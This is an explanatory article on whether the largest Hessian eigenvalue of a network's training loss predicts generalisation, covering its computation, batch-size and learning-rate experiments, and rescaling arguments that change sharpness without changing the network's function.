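# Does the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the training loss predict generalisation in deep networks?

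## The largest Hessian eigenvalue and what it would mean to predict generalisation

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_max, measures how steeply a neural network's training loss curves around the weights at which training ended. Researchers have long suspected that networks do better on unseen data when the loss around their weights is flat, and λ_max is one of the most common measures of flatness. This matters in practice because several training methods are designed to find flat solutions, and because a measure that predicted performance on new data from the training data alone would let engineers choose between networks without setting data aside for the comparison. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because "λ_max predicts generalisation" can mean several different things.

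### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A mid-sized image classifier has more than twenty million. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.05 if that probability is 0.95, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The training loss is the average loss over the training set, and the test loss is the average over examples not used in training.

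The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, as defined in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) subtracts error rates instead, and *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for the test accuracy that networks lose when trained on large batches of examples.

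A network with a small gap between training and test loss can still perform badly. One with a training loss of 2.0 and a test loss of 2.1 has a gap of 0.1 and is close to useless, while one with losses of 0.01 and 0.4 has a gap nearly four times as large and is far better. The distinction between gap and test loss matters less when every network in a comparison has a training loss near zero, because the two are then almost equal. Even then, test loss and test accuracy can rank networks differently, since a few confident mistakes can raise the loss a lot while barely changing the error rate.

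The training loss is a function of the network's weights, and its gradient is the list of its slopes, one per weight. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short step downhill, and the learning rate η scales each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples.

The Hessian of the training loss is the matrix of its second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes, so a network with d weights has a d × d Hessian. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions in weight space along which the Hessian acts as multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. At a minimum, moving a small distance t along an eigenvector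 with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λt²/2. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most steeply.

### The worst direction and the average direction

Sharpness is the general word for how fast the training loss rises when the weights move, and flatness is its opposite. To see why λ_max is a measure of it, take weights w with gradient g and Hessian H, and shift them by a small vector δ. To second order,

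L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so only the last term remains. If δ has components a₁, a₂, … along the Hessian's eigenvectors, this term is ½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …). Since a₁² + a₂² + … is the squared length of δ, a step of length at most ρ increases the loss most when it has length ρ and points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The worst loss increase within distance ρ is therefore about ρ²λ_max/2. For λ_max = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.05.

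Away from a minimum, the increase in loss also depends on the slope. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, derive an upper bound on the worst increase that adds ρ times the length of the gradient to the curvature term. If that length is 0.5, the slope contributes another 0.05 in the example above, as much as the curvature does, and at smaller ρ it contributes more than the curvature. So λ_max is a proxy for worst-case sharpness only where training has nearly converged, and only over distances short enough for a quadratic to approximate the loss. Cheng and colleagues measure loss increases over longer distances separately and find that these can rank networks quite differently from λ_max.

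The Hessian trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, determines how much the loss rises on average when the weights move in a random direction. For a random step of length ρ in d dimensions, the average rise is ρ² times the trace, divided by 2d. Consider two networks with a million weights each. The first has a Hessian with a single eigenvalue of 10 and zeros elsewhere, so its trace is 10. The second has a thousand eigenvalues of 10 and zeros elsewhere, so its trace is 10,000. Both have λ_max = 10, so they are equally sharp by that measure, and the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in each. A random step of that length raises the loss by an average of about 0.00000005 in the first network and 0.00005 in the second.

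The loss of a real network is nearly flat in many directions. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around sharp solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, on the order of 5% of the dimensions. Researchers disagree about which part of the spectrum to measure. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, warn that the top eigenvalues of a network with millions of weights may not represent how its loss landscape behaves. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) replaces both λ_max and the trace with a measure of how uneven the whole spectrum is.

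### Computing λ_max for millions of weights

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 23 million weights, so its Hessian H has some 530 trillion entries and would fill about 2,000 terabytes at four bytes an entry. The algorithms that extract eigenvalues need only the product of H with a chosen vector v, so the full matrix is never stored. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and v with respect to the weights gives exactly Hv, and takes roughly one extra backward pass through the network.

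Power iteration uses these products to estimate λ_max. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the top eigenvector by λ_max and every other part by less, so the vector turns towards the top eigenvector and the factor by which it is stretched approaches λ_max. Convergence is faster when the second eigenvalue is much smaller than the largest. A random vector in 23 million dimensions has about 1/4,800 of its length along the top eigenvector. If the second eigenvalue is 80% as large as the first, it takes about 38 multiplications in the worst case for that part to become as long as the rest. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) points out that power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so it occasionally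 returns a negative one.

The Lanczos algorithm uses the same Hessian-vector products more efficiently. It finds the best eigenvalue estimates within the span of v, Hv, H²v and so on, which gives several eigenvalues at once. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v.

Computation time also grows with the amount of data, since each product needs a pass over every example in the loss. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), one product for ResNet-50 took about five seconds on an ordinary processor with 128 images. With 50,000 images, a common training set size, it would take over half an hour, and one estimate needs many products. Researchers therefore often compute λ_max on a subset of the training data, as Kaur and colleagues did. Random subsets overstate λ_max on average, especially if they are small, because the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices never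 exceeds the average of their largest eigenvalues. Two values are therefore comparable only if they come from subsets of the same size.

Tracking λ_max at every training step used to be out of reach for large models. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) start each power iteration from the previous training step's eigenvector, which has barely changed, and need fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step for networks with billions of weights. They are mainly interested in training stability, so they track the top eigenvalue of the Hessian after the optimiser's rescaling of the weights, which differs from λ_max.

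### Why the stopping point matters

λ_max changes by orders of magnitude while a network trains. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a VGG network, an older type of image classifier, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset with steps so short that the path was nearly continuous. λ_max rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. At ordinary learning rates the rise stops much earlier, near 2/η, in the regime that gives their paper its title.

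With cross-entropy loss, λ_max usually falls again at the end of training. In a two-class problem, the curvature of this loss with respect to the network's raw output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The curvature is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Once a network classifies its training set correctly, further training mostly raises its confidence, so the Hessian shrinks while the decisions stay much the same. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that even in a linear classifier, once there are no training errors, scaling up the weights alone drives sharpness towards zero.

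A study that stopped one network early and another late could therefore find a difference in λ_max that reflects only training time. The usual remedy is to stop every network at the same training accuracy or loss. Kaur and colleagues stop at 99% training accuracy. Jiang and colleagues stop at a cross-entropy of 0.01 rather than after a fixed number of epochs, because if networks finish with different training losses, the loss itself predicts the generalisation gap, and any measure that correlates with the loss will seem predictive too. Even the small differences in final loss around 0.01 correlated with generalisation in their networks. An accuracy threshold is looser, because two networks at 99% can still differ in loss and hence in λ_max.

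Other measures drift in the same way. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tracked the path norm, computed from products of weights along the network's input-to-output paths, after training accuracy reached 100%. It fell slowly under SGD with momentum and rose under Adam, another common optimiser, although test error stayed on a comparable scale. They did not plot λ_max there, but it calls for the same care because it is sensitive to confidence.

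### Why a flat minimum might do better

The usual argument for flatness assumes that, because training and test data are different samples, the test loss is the training loss moved sideways by a small distance s. Weights at the bottom of a training valley then have a test loss λs²/2 above the bottom of the test valley, where λ is the curvature in the direction of the shift. For s = 0.1, the difference is 0.05 in a valley of curvature 10 and 5 in a valley of curvature 1,000. Keskar and colleagues sketch such a pair of valleys, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the intuitive appeal of sharpness to this shift.

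This picture assumes that the shift is equally large for sharp and flat valleys, and nothing in the geometry guarantees that. If the test landscape instead differs from the training landscape by a fixed extra slope c, the bottom of the valley moves by c/λ, and the test loss at the trained weights is c²/(2λ) above its minimum. With c = 1, this excess loss is 0.05 at curvature 10 and 0.0005 at curvature 1,000, so the sharp valley now does better. Experiments are needed to determine which assumption is closer to the truth for real networks.

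The idea that flat minima generalise better is older than the use of λ_max to measure flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) gave it its classic form in *Flat Minima*, building on their 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant, and they measure it by volume. Each weight has a tolerance, which is the furthest it can move before the network's outputs change noticeably. Together the tolerances define a box around the solution, and flatter minima have bigger boxes. Their argument uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. Weights with wide tolerances need few digits, so a network at a flat minimum is simple and should overfit less.

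Networks with the same λ_max can sit in minima of very different volume. In the earlier example, both networks have λ_max = 10. If their flat directions have a curvature of 0.001 instead of zero, the sharper network's tolerance is a hundred times narrower in each of the 999 directions where they differ. Specifying its weights then takes about 6.6 more bits per direction, or about 6,600 more in total. By the 1997 argument, we would strongly prefer the network with one steep direction, even though λ_max is the same for both.

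Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that penalises small boxes, and tested it on a task with noisy labels where no method can get below an error of 9.27%. They trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 points, each pair from the same starting weights. Ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above the minimum error, and the flat-minimum method between 0 and 0.25. The flat-minimum method was clearly better, but this is weaker evidence that flatness caused the improvement. The penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, and a smaller network might have done as well without any attempt to find a flat minimum.

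### Three claims under one phrase

The weakest claim is *correlation within a sweep*. Someone trains networks that differ in a single setting, such as batch size, and finds that those with smaller λ_max do better on test data.

*Prediction across setups* is a stronger claim, which requires the same ordering to hold when architecture, optimiser, dataset and training recipe vary. Someone who knew only the λ_max of two networks could then tell which would generalise better. The shifted-valley picture offers little support for this claim because it compares two points on one loss landscape, and networks of different sizes have different landscapes. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture and training set.

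*Causation* means that lowering λ_max improves test performance when everything else that affects test performance is held fixed. Neither of the other claims implies it. Causation doesn't guarantee prediction either, since larger effects could hide a real effect of λ_max. Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguish a good training penalty from a good explanatory measure. For example, penalising the squared size of the weights often improves test performance, but that size is an unreliable guide to which of two networks generalises better, because the weights of many networks can be rescaled without changing their outputs. Such rescaling can also change λ_max, and adaptive sharpness is meant to correct for this by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weight.

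Researchers mostly report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for the two claims about ordering. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the larger λ_max also has the larger test error or generalisation gap, and τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four networks with λ_max of 5, 20, 80 and 300 and test errors of 6.0%, 6.4%, 6.2% and 7.1% form six pairs. Five agree and one does not, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means identical orderings, −1 means reversed ones, and unrelated quantities give about 0. A negative τ means that the sharper networks tended to do better. Because τ uses only the order, it does not show whether a tenfold change in λ_max goes with a large or a trivial change in error.

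A single τ over a mixed collection of networks can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues consider a hypothetical measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. On their collection, its overall τ would be 0.362, but computing τ within each single-setting sweep and averaging the results gives only 0.11. Averaging can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures and found for each of them at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

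### What an intervention can show

Most of the evidence on λ_max comes from experiments that vary one setting, such as the learning rate, and record the results. Five outcomes are worth distinguishing.

| λ_max | Test performance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| falls | improves | Fits causation, and fits equally well a knob that acts on each separately |
| falls | stays the same | Lower λ_max was not enough to help here |
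| falls | gets worse | λ_max orders these networks the wrong way round |
| stays the same | improves | Something other than λ_max matters |
| stays the same | stays the same | The knob was too weak to test anything |

Kaur and colleagues report four of the five. Raising the learning rate with small batches lowered λ_max and improved accuracy. With large batches, it still lowered λ_max, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Very heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered λ_max and hurt accuracy. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network, changed accuracy at most learning rates but left λ_max roughly unchanged.

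How much each outcome matters depends on the claim being tested. If test performance improves while λ_max stays constant, λ_max could still affect generalisation, since test performance can have many causes. But the result does count against using λ_max to predict generalisation across setups that differ in that knob. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow for this with a weak hypothesis, under which the flattest networks generalise well but sharp ones may do so too. Flat networks that generalise badly are a problem even for the weak hypothesis. A defender of causation can still explain any single case of this kind by saying that the knob also did some unrelated harm that cancelled the benefit of flatness. That explanation is harder to sustain when knobs that work in quite different ways all give the same result.

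The result that persuades people most easily, a lower λ_max together with higher test accuracy, is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose a higher learning rate produces both. The flatter solution may have improved accuracy, or the higher learning rate may have separately led the network to learn more useful features, with flatness as a by-product. Both explanations are consistent with the same plot of accuracy against λ_max, and a finer sweep of learning rates only adds points to it. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to compare networks with equal λ_max and different learning rates, or with equal learning rates and different λ_max.

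Penalising sharpness during training can fail to show whether flatness improves generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is based on this idea and lowers the loss at a nearby worst-case point instead of at the current weights. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a penalty might not help even if flatness does. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, or the optimiser may already favour flat solutions without it. A good result is also ambiguous, because a penalty strong enough to lower λ_max changes the whole path of training, and so changes much else about the network.

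## Training with small and with large batches

In SGD, the batch size S is the number of training examples used to estimate the gradient at each step. An epoch is one pass through all N training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 250 gives 200 steps per epoch and a batch size of 5,000 gives 10.

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient of a batch of S examples and the gradient over all N training examples. It averages to zero, and when S is much smaller than N, its covariance is C/S, where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Increasing the batch from 250 to 5,000 images cuts the variance of the noise about twentyfold. When S = N, there is no noise, and the method is full-batch gradient descent. At a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch also means fewer steps, so it is hard to tell whether a change in λ_max or test accuracy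 comes from the noise or from the number of steps.

### Six networks and a sharpness measure

Keskar and colleagues popularised the sharpness hypothesis by training six networks with small and with large batches. Two were fully connected networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for speech recordings (TIMIT). The other four were image classifiers, a shallow and a deep one for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Small batches had 256 examples, and large batches had 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR). They trained each network with Adam from five random initialisations until the loss stopped improving.

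Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation, so the team searched for the highest loss inside a small box around the trained weights. Each weight w could move by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001 or 0.0005. They defined sharpness as 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss. If the original loss is near zero, a sharpness of 8.7 means that the loss rose by about 0.087. The table gives their average sharpness values for ε = 0.001.

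| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
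| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In every row, the large-batch network is sharper and less accurate. This is a correlation within a sweep, and the pattern is much less consistent across rows. The deep CIFAR-10 network trained with large batches has a sharpness of 925 and 87.3% test accuracy, while the shallow one trained with small batches has a sharpness of 28.6 and 80.0% test accuracy. The size of the increase in sharpness doesn't predict the drop in accuracy either. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became only nine times sharper and lost 3.1 points.

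This measure is related to λ_max, as Keskar and colleagues point out, but the two are not proportional. All the weights can move at once within the box. If the top eigenvector spreads evenly over a million weights, the box allows a step of length about 1 along it. If the eigenvector is concentrated on a single small weight, the step can only be about 0.001 long, and the same λ_max produces a rise a million times smaller. The sharpest networks are also far outside the range where a quadratic describes the loss. A sharpness of 925 means a rise of about 9, whereas random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Under a quadratic approximation at a minimum, halving ε would divide the sharpness by four. In the twelve cases Keskar and colleagues report, halving ε divides the sharpness by between 1.5 and 5.3, partly because their search for the highest loss was inexact.

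Keskar et al. (2017) attribute the flatter minima and better test accuracy of small-batch training to gradient noise, which they think pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch and started a large-batch run from each saved copy. Runs started from early copies ended up sharp and inaccurate, while those started after a certain epoch ended up both flatter and more accurate. This fits their explanation, but the small-batch phase may also have taught the network useful features that the large-batch phase kept.

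One result in their appendix fits less well. When they randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, the deep networks were at least as accurate with large batches as with small ones, at 90.3% against 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% against 63.1% on CIFAR-100. But most of the sharpness gap remained. The large-batch networks had sharpness values of 469 and 271, far above any in the small-batch column.

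### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

If noise drives SGD away from sharp minima, the learning rate η should matter as well as the batch size S, because it multiplies the noise in every step. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) approximated SGD by a stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with a steady drift and continuous random kicks. The learning rate and batch size enter this equation only through the ratio η/S, so doubling both should leave the path unchanged when progress is counted in epochs.

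To relate the ratio η/S to curvature, consider a single weight near a minimum with curvature λ, where the gradients of single examples have variance c. Gradient noise keeps pushing the weight away from the minimum, and the slope pulls it back. The two balance when the weight's variance is ηc/(2Sλ). The average loss above the minimum is λ/2 times this variance, or ηc/(4S), so λ cancels out. Curvature matters only if we also assume that the gradient covariance C equals the Hessian. Then c = λ, and summing over all directions gives an average loss of η/(4S) times the Hessian trace. With η = 0.1, S = 100 and a trace of 200, the average loss is 0.05. If η/S is ten times higher, a network needs a trace of 20 to have the same loss.

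This argument concerns the trace, which required too much computation to measure, so Jastrzębski and colleagues measured λ_max and the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues). They trained small four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with batch sizes from 25 to 1,000 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1. Among networks with about 100% training accuracy, those trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/S) tended to have a lower λ_max and higher validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training). Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy whatever the batch size.

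They also trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate or batch size in cycles. The constant schedule gave a λ_max of 19.5 and a test accuracy of 88.2%. The three cyclic schedules gave λ_max between 9.0 and 11.0 and accuracies between 89.9% and 90.2%. Lower λ_max went with higher accuracy here, but the cyclic schedules changed both the noise during training and the final λ_max, so either could explain the roughly two-point gain.

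The ratio of learning rate to batch size has limits as a summary of SGD. When Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied both by the same large factor, the training curves stopped matching, and this happened sooner on a smaller dataset. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) compared the competing formulas numerically. The results supported a relation with four factors, while the three-factor version of Jastrzębski and colleagues appeared to hold only in its special case.

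### Sharper networks that generalised better

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, tested the claim on λ_max itself, which they estimated by power iteration. They trained a 40-layer DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, on CIFAR-100 with batches of 64 and 4,096. They did this without regularisation and with three regularisers:

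- weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights;
- adversarial training, which adds images altered to raise the loss;
- their own spectral norm penalty, which holds down the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

Without regularisation, the larger batch raised λ_max and lowered test accuracy from 67.5% to 63.9%, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. The regularised networks tended to have a larger λ_max and still had higher test accuracy. Those trained with the spectral norm penalty had the largest λ_max, and their test accuracy was 70.9% with small batches and 69.7% with large ones. Those trained with weight decay reached 71.8% and 67.1%. So λ_max ranked the networks correctly by test accuracy when only the batch size changed, but not when the regulariser changed.

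Yoshida and Miyato suggest that the regularised networks have smaller weights, so a perturbation of a given size affects them more. If they are right, part of the rise in λ_max reflects the scale of the weights, not how well the network generalises. This helps defend the idea that some kind of flatness matters, but it doesn't help λ_max as a predictor. The evidence is also narrow, since they report λ_max for one architecture on one dataset.

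### Noise or number of steps

The studies so far leave open whether large batches hurt because they reduce noise or because they reduce the number of steps. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued for the steps. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 or 256. For a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, the larger batch lowered validation accuracy from 92.8% to 86.1%. They then made three changes, one on top of the other:

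1. Raising the learning rate by a factor of √32, about 5.7, brought accuracy to 89.3%.
2. Computing batch normalisation on groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch brought it to 90.5%.
3. Training for 32 times as many epochs, so that both versions took the same number of steps, brought it to 93.1%.

With all three changes, large batches did better than small ones on five of the six networks in the main comparison and 0.1 points worse on the sixth.

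This result rules out batch size itself as the cause of the gap. It also counts against η/S being the only control, since the ratio was still 5.7 times lower for the large-batch ResNet than for the small-batch one. The role of λ_max remains open because Hoffer and colleagues never measured it. They tracked the distance of the weights from their starting point, which grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, and argued that the weights need many steps to reach a wide minimum. That argument assumes that wide minima generalise better. The longer training may have lowered λ_max along with the test error, or it may have closed the accuracy gap while the networks stayed sharp, as augmentation did for Keskar and colleagues.

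Wen, Luk and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, trained with batches of 4,096 and added noise to every step while keeping the number of steps fixed. They scaled the noise so that each weight received roughly the noise variance of a batch of 128. This lowered λ_max in all the models where they measured it, in some cases to about the small-batch level, and recovered much of the lost accuracy. A VGG network on CIFAR-100 reached 72.8% with small batches, 69.5% with large ones and 72.1% with large batches plus noise. With noise of the same total variance spread equally over all weights, it reached only 71.4%, so how the noise is distributed over the weights matters too.

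This is some of the better evidence for the causal reading, since λ_max fell and accuracy rose without extra epochs. It has two weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tuned the learning rate schedule separately for each method, and the learning rate η affects λ_max directly; for example, it keeps λ_max near 2/η in full-batch training. They also corrected λ_max for differences in weight scale and confidence, and part of that correction used the test set, so their λ_max cannot be computed entirely from the training data.

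At the other extreme, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the batch noise in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. SGD with batches of 128 brought a ResNet-18 to 95.7% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 117,000 steps. Full-batch gradient descent took only 300 steps over the same 300 epochs and reached 75.4%. The table shows the results as they changed the training recipe.

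| Training | Steps | Final training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.7% |
| Full batch | 300 | 0.52 | 75.4% |
| Full batch, longer | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.4% |
| … with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.9% |
| … with clipping and gradient penalty | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.5% |

Gradient clipping caps the length of each step. Most of the original 20-point gap closed as the training loss fell, so that part of the gap arose because the full-batch network had not yet fitted its training data. The last two rows differ by 1.7 points, although their training losses are almost the same. A stronger version of the penalty reached 95.7%, level with SGD, in 39 times fewer steps. Good accuracy therefore requires neither batch noise nor a large number of steps, at least for this kind of network and dataset.

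The penalty adds η/4 times the squared length of the gradient to the loss, averaged over fixed blocks of training examples. Earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD with a finite learning rate approximately minimises the loss plus this same term. Geiping and colleagues thus replaced a side effect of SGD's noise with an explicit penalty.

They did not measure λ_max either. They plotted the loss along a random direction through each trained network, and the curve became flatter with clipping and the penalty. Such a plot mostly reflects the Hessian trace, not λ_max. Their experiment shows that noise is unnecessary for good generalisation, but it does not settle whether flatness is necessary.

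### When SGD ends at a sharp minimum

In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) build a theoretical model on the penalty that Geiping and colleagues added. They start from the approximation that SGD minimises the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so this extra term consists entirely of gradient noise. Among equally good minima, SGD should therefore end at the one where gradients vary least between examples, which need not be the flattest.

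Xu and colleagues solve the case of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. The simplest example that shows the effect has two layers, two inputs and two outputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The labels are y₁ = x₁ + ε₁ and y₂ = x₂ + ε₂, where the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ have variances 1 and σ². The best network copies each input to its output. It can do this by multiplying x₁ by 1/a in the first layer and by a in the second, and x₂ by 1/b and then by b. Every nonzero choice of a and b gives the same function and the same loss.

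The curvature depends on the choice of a and b. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are a² + 1/a², a² + 1/b², b² + 1/a² and b² + 1/b². The smallest possible λ_max is 2, at a = b = 1, while a = 10 and b = 1 give 101.

To find where SGD ends up, add the squared gradients of all eight weights, averaged over the data. The total is

(1 + σ²)(1/a² + 1/b²) + 2(a² + σ²b²).

The first part comes from the second-layer weights, whose gradients are the label noise times a hidden unit's activity. The second part comes from the first-layer weights, which receive the label noise after it passes back through the second layer. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a² = √((1 + σ²)/2) and b² = a²/σ.

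With equal noise, σ = 1, the solution is a = b = 1, and SGD ends at the flattest minimum. With σ = 10, a² is about 7.1 and b² about 0.71, so λ_max is about 7.1 + 1.4 = 8.5. With σ = 100, λ_max is about 72. It rises because of a second-layer weight that connects the first hidden unit to the noisy output. The best value of this weight is zero, but every noisy label moves it in proportion to how active the hidden unit is. A smaller 1/a reduces this movement, but a then has to grow to keep the first output correct, which raises the curvature.

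The same effect appears with more layers. Xu and colleagues prove that the Hessian trace at the selected minimum grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest label-noise variance. They prove the same bounds for λ_max when the input, label-noise and target matrices are aligned. Training selects the flattest minimum only if the label noise has equal variance across outputs and is uncorrelated between them. With unit noise variance, the gradient covariance also equals the Hessian in this model, as Jastrzębski and colleagues had to assume to bring curvature into their formula.

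Xu and colleagues found that the trace rose and then levelled off as they made the label noise more uneven, in experiments with small nonlinear networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped, as the theory predicts. They suggest that uneven noise is common in practice. In text, for example, words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns.

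The theory covers only small learning rates and does not describe the path of training or the edge of stability. It also cannot reproduce the link between η/S and λ_max that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured. In the small-learning-rate limit, batch size changes the strength of the extra term but not where its minimum lies, so small and large batches should end at the same λ_max if training runs long enough.

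In the example, a and b have no effect on the network's outputs. The networks at the minima with λ_max values of 2 and 72 therefore make identical predictions on every input, so their test losses are the same.

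## Rescaling the weights without changing the function

Two weights are enough to build networks that make identical predictions and differ enormously in λ_max. Let a network multiply its input x by a and then by b, so that its output is abx. Give it one training example, x = 1 with label y = 1, and use half the squared error as the loss:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Any pair with ab = 1 fits this example perfectly and outputs x for every other input x, so all such pairs have the same test loss on any test set.

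The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal. When ab = 1, its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and its trace is a² + b². The determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues and the trace is their sum, so the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². λ_max is therefore 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1.

The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss stays at zero. The loss rises as the weights move off the curve, much faster from some points than from others. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, raising b by 0.1 doubles the output and increases the loss from 0 to 0.5. At a = b = 1, the step of the same length that increases the loss most changes each weight by about 0.07, and the loss reaches only 0.011.

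Along the curve, λ_max equals a² + 1/a², so rescaling the weights can make it arbitrarily large but can't reduce it below 2. With a label of k instead of 1, the minimum is 2|k|, and there is still no upper limit.

### ReLU networks

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. If α is positive, max(αz, 0) = α·max(z, 0), so multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α doesn't change the network's outputs. This function-preserving rescaling works for a single unit or a whole layer. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) pairs it with another symmetry, reordering the hidden units, which only shuffles the rows and columns of the Hessian and so leaves λ_max the same.

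In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) rescaled whole layers to challenge the common measures of flatness. In a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices θ₁ and θ₂, replacing these with αθ₁ and θ₂/α divides the second derivatives between first-layer weights by α², multiplies those between second-layer weights by α², and leaves the mixed ones unchanged. In the two-weight example, going from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 changes the diagonal entries of the Hessian from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100.

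Their theorem covers any minimum of such a network where the Hessian is not zero. For every number M, some α gives a network with the same outputs and a λ_max of at least M. The proof uses the fact that no eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so a non-zero Hessian has a positive trace and at least one positive diagonal entry, γ. That entry is the curvature along one weight, and λ_max is at least as large as the curvature in any direction. If the weight is in the first layer, rescaling turns γ into γ/α², which equals M when α = √(γ/M). For γ = 0.01 and M = 1,000,000, α is 0.0001. If the weight is in the second layer, a large enough α also raises the entry to M. The Hessian trace is then at least M too, because at a minimum it is at least as large as λ_max.

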